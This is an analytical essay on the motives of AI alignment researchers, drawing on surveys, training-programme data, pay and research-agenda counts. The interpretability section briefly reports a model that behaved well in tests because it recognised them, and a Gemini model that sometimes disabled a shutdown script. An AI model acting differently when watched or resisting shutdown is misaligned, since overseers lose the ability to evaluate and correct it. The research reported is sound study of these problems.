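Alignment researchers who were less patient saw slightly more promise in theoretical work (a correlation of 0.19). Berg and colleagues suggest that these researchers feel less urgency, so they don't mind research that takes longer to become useful. Patience would explain less than 4 percent of the differences in enthusiasm for theory. The result was only moderately significant (p = 0.03), and a survey that compares dozens of answers will produce some correlations of this size by chance.

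The survey asked respondents to describe the typical alignment researcher. Their answers, which AE Studio had a language model summarise, mentioned "pragmatic altruism" and a mixture of ambition and intrinsic motivation. These are opinions about colleagues, and they could be badly wrong. In another part of the survey, respondents overestimated by a factor of about two and a half how much the community valued high intelligence.

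In Berg and colleagues' survey, the most popular research directions were evaluations, which test what AI systems can and will do, and interpretability, which studies how they work inside. Berg and colleagues suspect that people like these partly because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. That would be a taste for recognition, but the survey had no question that could test the idea.

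### The dispute over the sample

AE Studio found nearly all its respondents by posting on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss the dangers of AI. When it published the results there, a reader who had started the survey and given up objected that the sample was probably unusual. The reader expected the respondents to be junior, less involved in the field and often not fully employed in it, and the "leaders" among them to run small or informal organisations. Some people might also have declined to answer, or answered less candidly, because they didn't know the company running the survey.

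AE Studio's researchers replied that about 80 percent of respondents had funding for their work and about 75 percent had done it for more than a year. Respondents came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the evaluation organisation METR and about twenty other organisations. The researchers added that the survey took around 15 minutes and earned a $40 donation to charity, or $160 an hour.

The reply answers the suggestion that the respondents were mostly hobbyists, but it is less convincing about their seniority. The list of employers shows only that at least one person from each organisation took part, and it includes several training programmes. The donations also raise doubts about seniority. Berg and colleagues report giving $3,720 to AI safety organisations, at $40 for each eligible respondent, which implies 93 eligible respondents. Of these, 63 chose one of two training programmes for newcomers,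 AI Safety Camp and MATS. Some may have thought that training was the best use of $40, but others had probably been through the programmes themselves.

For a study of motives, the way AE Studio recruited people matters more than their seniority. A forum where people discuss AI catastrophe is more likely to reach researchers who care about preventing one than those who came to alignment from a machine learning doctorate because they liked the problems. The $40 donation may have had a similar effect, since it appeals most to people who like giving to charity. AE Studio gave everyone the same offer, so nobody can test for this by comparing groups with different rewards, as Bertolotti and colleagues did with professors.

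### People who want to do good

AE Studio also surveyed about 250 members of the effective altruism community, people who try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. They worked on various causes other than technical alignment research. They scored higher than the alignment researchers on compassion, agreeableness and conscientiousness.

If compassion alone drew people to alignment, we would expect the opposite result. The effective altruists also overestimated how promising their community found work on AI. On average, they rated work on AI risk and other threats to humanity's survival 3.84 out of 5 for promise, but guessed that the community would rate it 4.43. They rated global health and animal welfare as more promising.

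Somebody who badly wants to help others may end up distributing malaria nets if she doubts that AI is dangerous or that research can make it safer. Both groups may have strong mission motivation and differ mainly in what they believe. The two surveys fit this explanation but can't rule out others, such as that the alignment researchers cared less about other people and more about difficult technical problems.

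### What AI researchers believe about the risks

Larger surveys of AI researchers also ask mostly about beliefs. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest, which drew on 4,260 people who had recently posted AI papers online. The survey ran in June and July 2024, so it is hardly more recent than AE Studio's. About 7.6 percent of those invited replied, and 77 percent of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

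The survey asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. About 11 percent named malicious use, 10 percent misuse and 9 percent misinformation. Only 3 percent named existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or irreversibly harm it, and 4 percent named alignment or control. Among people who thought AGI was inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who didn't.

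O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology. The finding that 3 percent named extinction as their worry is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because the question asked for only one worry. A researcher who feared extinction but feared election fraud more would not have mentioned extinction.

The survey came closer to asking about autonomy with a question on the technology industry's influence, and a majority agreed that the industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. But a researcher can object to the industry's influence on the field while having complete freedom in her own work. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's earlier report on the same survey, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists thirteen findings, none of them about why people do AI research.

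*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for the beliefs behind disagreements about AI catastrophe. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings for five of the statements.

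| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

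The safety researchers look very different from the others, but there were very few of them. Every average in their column is a whole number divided by seven, so the column almost certainly describes seven people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, where Field did the study.

The other columns are a better guide, and they show how much the answers depend on wording. Overall, 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Evidently, someone can say that researchers should be concerned about a danger without worrying about it much, let alone wanting to spend a career on it.

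Field also found that respondents who knew the ideas of alignment research were more worried. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Only 21 percent of respondents knew it fairly well or better. Those who knew it better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, though the correlation was modest (−0.23).

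Field suspects that some scepticism comes from not having read the research, though people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. Field had each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random, that ranged from an alarming account of the near future to an ordinary news article. Their opinions barely changed. This is slight evidence against the idea that reading changes minds, because a five-minute passage is a weak test.

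Beliefs seem to affect who considers working on alignment. According to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, AI researchers hardly ever worried about the risks unless they thought AGI would happen, and those who expected it sooner were more interested in doing alignment research. Among the 67 researchers whose university ranking and views on the risk arguments were both known, those at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic to the arguments. This could be because the arguments circulate more at those universities, rather than because researchers there care more about humanity.

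A comment beneath *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* mentions a survey about what "converted" people, which seems to be the closest anyone has come to asking alignment researchers why they entered the field. About 70 people answered, and the organisers offered to share the results privately. The survey asked which arguments about AI risk had persuaded people, so it too was about beliefs.

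### People who trained for the field

Training programmes know more about the people who enter alignment, because they select them and keep in touch afterwards. The best documented is MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for around three months in Berkeley or London. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46 percent) replied. Of those who replied, 78 percent worked on alignment, either for an organisation or independently.

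Only one of the 72 worked on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. Two others who answered too late for the main analysis also did, which makes three in 74. People who have moved into capabilities work may be less willing to answer a survey from an alignment programme, so the true share may be higher. In its 2026 announcement, MATS says 80 percent of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security, which is close to the survey's figure.

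Alumni who stay in the field may be motivated by the mission, the puzzles or the salary, and their career plans suggest some of each. One alumnus who was about to join Anthropic cited the usefulness of the alignment work there, experience with the most advanced models, career capital and savings. Another had about ten project ideas and preferred those that would connect with other people's research, because they thought a write-up that got a few upvotes on LessWrong and was then forgotten wasn't worth producing. Merton would have been familiar with this wish for others to use one's results, which is partly a desire for recognition and partly a desire to be useful.

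A third alumnus had applied for AI safety jobs for years and had begun to doubt that their "counterfactual impact", the difference a person makes compared with what would have happened anyway, would be good. Owen would reason this way when he counts only the benefit he adds. A taste for puzzles or prestige does not easily explain this doubt.

However, MATS's question about career plans invited alumni to describe their "theory of change", meaning how their work would improve the world. The answers therefore can't show how many alumni would have mentioned such a goal unprompted. MATS also chose which answers to publish.

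MATS tried to measure mission motivation more directly by having mentors rate their scholars, as it calls its trainees. It reported that in the winter of 2023–24, mentors gave the median scholar 8 out of 10 for commitment to reducing the risks from AI, and 85 percent of scholars got 6 or more. A 5 meant a scholar who was partly motivated by AI risk but might switch focus entirely "if it became too personally inconvenient". Mentor ratings are better than self-ratings, and the definition sensibly refers to what a person would sacrifice.

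A critic on LessWrong pointed out that many of the mentors worked at the leading AI companies or closely with them. People who chose those jobs themselves are not ideal judges of whether scholars want them for the money and status. MATS answered that mentors from these companies had given lower scores, averaging 7.3 against 8.0 from the other mentors. Among the scholars who got 5 or less, 63 percent had a mentor at one of the companies, compared with 27 percent of the rest.

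MATS thought this meant that company mentors were stricter, or had more scholars with weak motivation, or both. The critic found the second explanation much more likely. The programme had only 63 scholars, so the low-scoring group was about nine people, too few to settle the question.

The scores also depend on what scholars let their mentors see. Scholars need their mentors' good opinion, and when MATS surveyed alumni again in 2025, 21 of them said a mentor's reference had helped their careers. Applicants have a similar incentive. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer of 2026, and MATS asked about their motivation in the first stage, which gave anyone who mainly likes mathematics a reason to hide it.

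When a programme selects people for their motivation, its alumni are a poor guide to the field as a whole. Its influence is also hard to judge, because people who were already committed might have entered alignment anyway. The organisers of a 2022 course on alignment counted 123 graduates who later worked more or less full-time on AI safety, but estimated that only 20 of them would not have done so without the course.

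### Pay as evidence of a mission

If surveys of motives are missing or biased, pay might reveal what people want. Stern inferred a taste for science from the lower salaries that biologists accepted, and the same reasoning should work for a mission. A person who takes a job that pays *w* when she could earn *y* elsewhere must value everything else about the job at no less than

*y* − *w*

In a survey by MATS, 30 percent of the alumni surveyed said they would have joined the programme without pay. MATS paid scholars $4,800 a month in the summer of 2023, and alumni had often said they would have come for less. The search found no other figure of this kind.

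Those alumni must have valued the programme at least as much as the money they could have earned in those months. Some of that value was surely the mission, but MATS also provided mentors, housing and a way into a competitive field. In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni said it had improved their research skills and 30 said it had strengthened their CVs. A student who works unpaid for three months to get a better job is investing in a career, as a biologist may be when she accepts less pay to publish. The alumni also answered after the programme, when many already had the jobs it led to.

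MATS acted on these answers. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that it cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour because of feedback from alumni. The stipend for summer 2026 was $15,000 for 12 weeks, or about $31 an hour for a 40-hour week. MATS thus paid less to entrants who would accept less, as companies that let scientists publish do in Stern's account. It had about 18 applicants for each place, so it could probably have paid even less.

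The comparison becomes much harder after training, because the companies that build the most advanced AI systems also employ alignment researchers and pay them very well. In an invented example, Mei has offers of $550,000 to improve a company's products, $500,000 to join the same company's alignment team, and $150,000 to work at a safety charity. Ravi has offers of $140,000 to write software for a bank and $150,000 to work at the same charity.

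Suppose Mei joins the alignment team and Ravi joins the charity. Ravi earns less than a third of what Mei does, but he has given up no pay, because the charity was the better-paid of his two offers. We therefore can't tell from his choice whether he cares about AI safety. Mei has given up $50,000 a year, but we can't tell much from that about how strongly she feels, because $50,000 matters less to somebody earning half a million than to Ravi.

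Mei might also be so devoted to the mission that she would have worked for nothing. If she thinks the company's models are what alignment research most needs, she would see the best-paid alignment job as the most useful one too. We can't tell from her high salary whether she has a mission, because someone with no interest in AI safety might take the same job. A charity's low salary would put that person off if they had a better offer.

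People entering the field seem to want jobs at AI companies. The winter 2023–24 MATS scholars were most interested in working at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. MATS acknowledged that money and status might partly motivate some of them, but also said that most were working on topics for which those companies had world-leading teams. A DeepMind employee added that some alignment research needs direct access to the most advanced models. The scholars' preference could therefore reflect money and status, the research opportunities, or both.

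Some alignment researchers in lower-paid jobs may have wanted higher-paid ones. MATS found that most scholars who stayed on for an extension of its 2024 programme aimed to work at a leading AI company, but it found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and succeeded. An independent researcher living on a small grant may therefore have failed to get a better-paid job rather than turned one down. Measuring how much pay researchers gave up requires knowing which offers they had. Stern collected this information for biologists, but nobody seems to have done so for alignment researchers.

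In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to recruit leading AI researchers with pay packages that news reports put at $100 million or more, and several people refused. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that many of his staff had turned Meta down. For those who refused, *y* − *w* appears to have been very large.

But Anthropic's staff also held shares in a company whose value was rising fast, so their true *w* was much higher than their salaries. Somebody who expects to become rich anyway gives up little comfort by refusing to become richer. Those who refused may also have liked their colleagues or doubted that Meta's project would succeed. Amodei had good reason to present his staff as people whom money couldn't buy. Meta was mainly looking for people who could build more powerful models, so even if a sense of mission explains some of the refusals, they are weak evidence about alignment researchers.

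## Whether a sense of mission leads alignment researchers to different problems

Alignment researchers' pay is weak evidence of their motives, but their choice of problems might be stronger evidence. Someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should sometimes work on different problems from someone who wants good puzzles or a long list of publications. One view is that a sense of mission does change what people study. Another is that people drift towards problems that are tractable, publishable or funded, and that the mission mostly changes the reason they give for their choice. A third possibility is that curiosity and the mission usually lead to the same problems, in which case researchers' choices alone would not be enough to tell the two motives apart.

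Nobody seems to have tested these views against each other. The evidence consists mostly of researchers' accounts of themselves and their colleagues, many written to win an argument.

### Before the field offered rewards

Some people worked on the dangers of advanced AI long before it was a good career move. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, was a pioneer, as a commenter recalls on *The Field of AI Alignment*, a 2024 LessWrong post by the researcher John Wentworth. Universities then offered few jobs and little prestige in the subject, though no one seems to have measured how little. In the model of problem choice, researchers could expect almost no recognition for such work, so anyone who chose it must have found it very interesting or cared a lot about its benefits.

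That makes careerism an unlikely motive for the pioneers, but it doesn't rule out curiosity. In its research programme, agent foundations, MIRI looks for a mathematical theory of what agents are and how they make decisions, and plenty of people would enjoy that work even if they weren't worried about a catastrophe. A small community can also give its members recognition, so a young researcher whose essays impress the twenty people she most admires may not miss a university's approval.

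The same commenter says MIRI later "essentially declared defeat", which is more telling. A mathematician who only wants an interesting problem has no reason to despair that the answer may come too late to help. But people also give up on puzzles they can't solve, so this is suggestive at best.

### An interpretability team changes direction

A better-documented case is the Google DeepMind team that studies how AI models work inside. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team explains that it has given up trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely and now picks the problems it thinks will most help the arrival of AGI go well.

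Much of the team's work in 2024 was on sparse autoencoders. These tools split a model's internal activity into many simpler components, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that each component represents one idea. The team judged its improvements by how accurately the components could rebuild the original activity. It now says it learned little this way, because nobody knew how accurate the reconstruction needed to be.

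The team learned more from concrete tests. It had predicted that a classifier built from these components would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The components also worked poorly for removing knowledge from a model, though they worked well for finding things nobody had thought to look for. The team cut back its work on them because it no longer thought they justified the field's investment.

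Research at another company, Anthropic, supported the same conclusion. Its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in alignment tests, largely because it could tell that they were tests. When researchers found the pattern of activity linked to this awareness and subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method.

The change of direction is good evidence that a mission can affect choices, because the researchers' training and employer stayed the same while their estimate of the old agenda's benefit fell. Researchers who cared only about how interesting the work was would have had less reason to move, especially since the team admits to a bias towards "fancy" and intellectually satisfying techniques. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had become a convert to probes,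 simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and called them "really boring". When the team investigated why a Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, it began by reading the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt made that clear, the model always complied, and the team investigated no further.

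However, these researchers had the same mission when they pursued the old agenda. The mission may have made them care that the agenda was failing, but they learned it was failing from the tests. Without those tests, a team with the same mission might still be improving its autoencoders.

Newer models also offered new subjects to study, and the team advises researchers to look for settings few people have explored, since that is where easy discoveries remain. Someone who wanted only recognition would give the same advice. The team denies that it needed to prove itself useful to Google and says it has a lot of autonomy. A company's employees would probably say this whether or not it was true, but the team also points out that several researchers outside the AI companies had argued for the same approach.

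The team's opinion of other researchers fits the mission view less well. The team expects curiosity-driven basic science to be over-represented relative to its value, because many researchers find it the most appealing. If so, the change of direction is unusual, and much of the field chooses problems out of interest. The team describes this as an impression and says it is hard to judge.

### Searching under the streetlight

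Wentworth thinks that most alignment researchers work on easy problems instead of the ones that might decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he lost them in the park.

His main explanation could hold even if every researcher had a sense of mission. In his example, two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when its outputs would mislead people. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that people can judge their claims. He produces something small but tangible, feels that he is making progress, and gets more funding.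 Funders can easily see that Bob has made progress on something, but they can't easily tell whether it matters.

As an invented example of how strong this effect could be, suppose 100 newcomers, all equally devoted to the mission, split evenly between hard problems and easy ones. At each funding round, 80 percent of those on easy problems have enough results to continue, against 30 percent of those on hard ones. After three rounds, about 26 people are still working on easy problems and one on a hard one. A survey of those remaining would find them sincere about the mission, though nearly all would be working on problems where progress is easy to show funders.

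Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A third newcomer, Carol, notices the core difficulty, sees no way to start, and reflexively turns back to something easier. She then finds a reason for doing so, such as that the easier version will make useful marginal progress. In her case, the sense of mission changes only how she explains her choice of problem.

The replies disagree about whether this happens. One commenter doubted it, claiming that researchers win approval by pointing out new difficulties. Another answered that five years earlier people had openly said the real problems were too hard and they needed to eat and have friends. A third had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over two years and thought the vast majority were doing comfortable, tractable things. These are all impressions, and the third commenter describes themselves as a generalist and a lurker.

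In the most useful reply, a researcher wrote that junior people have an incentive to "paper grind", or produce papers, for longer than they should. The researcher had recently stopped doing so, and said they would have stopped sooner if short grants had not required visible progress. This is one person's account, but in this case funding changed the researcher's work while, as far as we can tell, their motives stayed the same.

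Wentworth assumes that most researchers work on unimportant problems and links to arguments elsewhere. He also blames recruitment through effective altruism clubs at universities, which he thinks supply mostly ordinary undergraduates. Someone with figures from MATS replied that only about 20 percent of its recent scholars had been undergraduates, and that student groups ranked behind personal recommendations, posts on X, courses, LessWrong and 80,000 Hours as a source of applicants. That weakens his account of who enters the field, but the story of Alice and Bob would apply to any newcomers.

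### Why tractable problems don't settle the matter

Several replies argue that it is sensible to start with the easier problems if the answer might lie there. One reviewer of Wentworth's post says that much of what he condemns is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems.

The expected benefit of a project can be written as

*B* = *p* × *V*

where *p* is the chance that the researcher's work makes the difference and *V* is how much a success would reduce the risk. Suppose a hard problem would cut the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and one more researcher has a 1 in 1,000 chance of tipping the balance. That is worth 0.005 points. If an easier problem would cut it by only 0.1 points but she has a 1 in 10 chance of success, it is worth 0.01 points, twice as much. A researcher who cared about nothing but the mission would take the easier problem.

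Wentworth would reply that *V* is practically zero for most of the easy problems. Two people with identical motives could disagree about this, because it is a question about AI. Another commenter guesses that the opposite mistake, sticking for too long with irrelevant problems or doomed approaches, has historically done as much harm in alignment as choosing easy problems.

A researcher may pick a tractable problem because it is more likely to reduce risk or because it is more likely to produce a paper. For most projects both chances rise together, so her choice doesn't show which reason she had.

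### When curiosity and mission agree

Curiosity is just as hard to separate from the mission. The DeepMind team writes that some of its projects, such as working out why a model is deceptive, satisfy its members' desire for scientific beauty as well as their wish to help. The team also describes a group at Anthropic whose members pick an interesting question or behaviour and study it out of curiosity until they understand it. The group often turns the result into something useful afterwards, as it did with the model that could recognise tests.

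Some researchers think that following curiosity is the best way to serve the mission. A critic replying to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody can foresee how the most important breakthroughs will help, and asks the reader to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world. A mission-driven researcher who accepted this argument would follow her curiosity for the sake of the mission, so her choices would look like those of a colleague who had never thought about AI catastrophe.

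Another commenter says that curiosity has generally driven their work but hesitates to recommend this, noting that curiosity was also a main driver of the AI progress that created the danger. They think they have been lucky that their curiosity has matched what is good more than most people's has.

Even Wentworth's complaint could come from either a sense of mission or a taste for physics-style research. He thinks physicists tend to see footholds on the hard problems, and he praises a conference of mostly theoretical researchers. The reviewer who defends tractability says most of the post reads as someone who likes physics-style research complaining about other people's taste. Wentworth presumably believes humanity needs this research. Both could be true, and either motive would lead him to the same problems.

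A researcher's choices therefore reveal most about her motives when those motives conflict, as when she takes up dull but useful work or leaves a fascinating problem because it won't help. The DeepMind team did some of each, so its change of direction is better evidence of motive than the choices of researchers who work on problems they find both interesting and important.

### What counts of research can show

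The broadest overview of what alignment researchers work on is *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a project of Arb Research. It sorts papers and blog posts from the year to 30 November 2025 into roughly 70 research agendas. The table counts the outputs that the review lists under each broad heading, excluding those it lists by company. Some outputs appear under more than one agenda, so the shares are approximate.

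| Kind of work | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and controlling models' behaviour from outside | 222 | 29% |
| Studying how models work inside | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations, including attacks on current models | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Systems of several AIs or of AIs and people | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 25 | 3% |
| Designs meant to be safe from the start | 13 | 2% |

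The largest single agenda, attacking current models to see what they do, has 57 outputs. Sparse autoencoders and related methods have 44, reverse-engineering has 33, and the pragmatic approach that the DeepMind team now favours has 3. The low count doesn't show that the field ignored the team's advice, because the advice appeared just as the review's year ended. In a talk dated 1 December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda said that he had published it the day before.

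Theory's small share supports Wentworth less than it seems to. According to the review's *Methodology* page, the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems people can already write a paper about. A theorist who spends the year confused about a hard question adds nothing to the total, so counting papers will make any field look as if it prefers publishable problems.

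Research outputs are also a poor measure of effort. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 people, mostly at AI companies, work on iterative alignment, which adjusts models by repeatedly correcting their outputs. But the two agendas with that name together list 18 research outputs. The search also included every paper on a large preprint site whose title or abstract mentioned "AI safety" or "AI alignment". Some of these papers may come from researchers who are working on a fashionable topic and have no interest in preventing a catastrophe.

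The counts can show which problems attract published work and which are neglected. By the review's estimate, for example, 24 agendas would help with specifying human values and only 6 with making AI systems accept correction or shutdown. They don't explain the difference, because nobody asked the researchers why they chose their problems.

The review contains a hint that researchers' beliefs about the difficulty of alignment influence which problems they choose. For each agenda, Arb Research guessed how hard alignment would have to be for the work to matter. It matched all nine theoretical agendas to pessimistic or worst-case scenarios, and iterative alignment to the average case. Perhaps theorists are no more devoted to the mission than the people who adjust models, but expect the problem to be harder.

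The review also gives almost every agenda a theory of change, so a researcher who joined an agenda for the puzzles, the salary or the co-authors can still find a mission-based reason for it. If she gives that reason, it is weak evidence of why she chose the agenda.

### Employers, funders, training and tools

Even if a survey found that researchers with a stronger sense of mission worked on different problems, there would be at least four possible explanations besides the mission itself.

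Employers control access to the most advanced models, and the DeepMind team says it considers this access when choosing projects. Someone who joins an AI company because of the mission may study its latest model because they have access to it. Wentworth suspects that companies also favour safety views compatible with racing to build AGI, which would affect the choices of everyone they hire. Arb Research, however, quotes Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, as saying "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything" because researchers work on what they want. Comparing colleagues at the same company would remove the company's average influence, as it did in Sauermann and Cohen's analysis of patents, but not the effect of whom it chooses to hire.

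Funders influence which problems researchers choose through the length of their grants as well as their preferences. In the replies to Wentworth, someone involved in running MATS wished that new researchers could get one or two years of unconditional funding, so that they wouldn't feel the pressure of six-month grants. If people with more savings find it easier to ignore such deadlines, the effect of their wealth could be mistaken for devotion.

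Training limits which problems people know about. A commenter complained that a popular introductory course had dropped its module on agent foundations, and people rarely choose a problem they have never encountered. The DeepMind team tells researchers to use their comparative advantage, so a physicist and a programmer with the same mission should choose different problems.

Tools can change which problems a field works on without changing anyone's motives. One critic of Wentworth argues that early alignment theory rested on loose analogies and simplifying assumptions, and that the field became grounded only when researchers could experiment on real machine learning models. Many of the people who moved to experiments may have had the same motives as before.

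### A survey that could separate the motives

A stated-choice experiment could avoid most of these problems, because its designer decides which projects are available. Respondents would choose between two invented projects that differ in interest, publishability, expected risk reduction and pay.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | You would find the work absorbing | You would find the work routine |
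| Publication | Unlikely to lead to a paper | Likely to lead to a paper at a leading conference |
| Risk reduction, according to experts you trust | Slight | Substantial |
| Salary | $190,000 | $150,000 |

The question specifies how much each project would reduce the risk, which keeps disagreements about AI out of the answers as far as possible. For the same reason, it shouldn't name real agendas. Someone who thinks debate is useless won't believe that a debate project would reduce risk substantially, whatever the experts say.

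If each feature has two levels and the projects always differ on all four features, there are eight possible pairs. One project in each pair reduces risk more, and each of the other three advantages can belong to either project, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 combinations. Eight questions per person would cover them all. In one pair, the same project has every advantage, which helps to catch people who aren't paying attention.

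The analyst would then estimate the weights in

score = *a* × *I* + *r* × *R* + *b* × *B* + *m* × *W*

which is the earlier model of problem choice with salary, *W*, added. *R* here is publishability, which stands in for recognition. Suppose substantial instead of slight risk reduction adds 0.6 to a project's score, and an extra $40,000 of salary adds 0.4. The average respondent would then give up about $60,000 a year for the greater reduction in risk.

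Each view predicts a different pattern:

- If the mission changes choices, people will give up interest, publications and pay to reduce risk, and those who say the mission matters more to them will give up more.
- If it changes mainly the stated reason, people will rate the mission highly but usually pick the publishable project, even when the other one reduces risk more.
- If curiosity and mission merely overlap, both will affect the answers, because the survey varies them separately. But when respondents rate the real projects open to them, the interesting ones will nearly always be the ones they think useful.

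Suppose 150 people make 8 choices each, or 1,200 choices. If half of the choices went to the project that reduces risk more, and all 1,200 were independent, the margin of error would be 2.8 percentage points either way. But they wouldn't be independent. Someone who puts risk reduction first in one question will probably do so in the next, so her eighth answer adds less than her first. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two choices by the same person, the data are worth only

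1,200 / (1 + 7 × *ρ*)

independent choices, where 7 is the number of other choices that each person makes.

| Correlation *ρ* | Equivalent independent choices | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | ±2.8 points |
| 0.1 | 706 | ±3.7 points |
| 0.2 | 500 | ±4.4 points |
| 0.5 | 267 | ±6.0 points |

Nobody knows the correlation for alignment researchers, so a pilot study would have to estimate it. If it is 0.2, which is a working guess, the survey could easily distinguish a 60 percent rate of choosing the safer project from a 50 percent rate.

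Asking each person more questions would help little. Eight choices from one person are equivalent to 3.3 independent ones, 16 are equivalent to 4, and no number of choices from one person is equivalent to more than 5.

It is harder to find out whether people who say they are driven by the mission choose differently from those who don't. If the 150 respondents split into two groups of 75, the margin of error on the difference between them is 8.8 points. The true difference would have to be about 12 or 13 points for the survey to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Detecting a 6-point difference would take roughly 650 people, about five times as many alignment researchers as AE Studio reached. A survey of 150 could therefore show whether the average researcher would give up other things for risk reduction, but it would probably miss a modest link between motives and choices.

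It also could not classify individuals, because about one in seven people who picked projects by tossing a coin would choose the safer one at least six times out of eight.

Respondents may also choose the safer project to look good, especially if they have just rated how much they care about the mission. The organisers could ask a random half of them for those ratings before the choices and the other half afterwards. If the people who rated first picked the safer project more often, some of their choices would reflect a wish to be consistent. The organisers could also record each person's current project and ask a year later what they had moved to and which alternatives they had turned down. If the survey choices match real ones, researchers who gave up interesting or publishable projects in the survey should have done so more often in their work.
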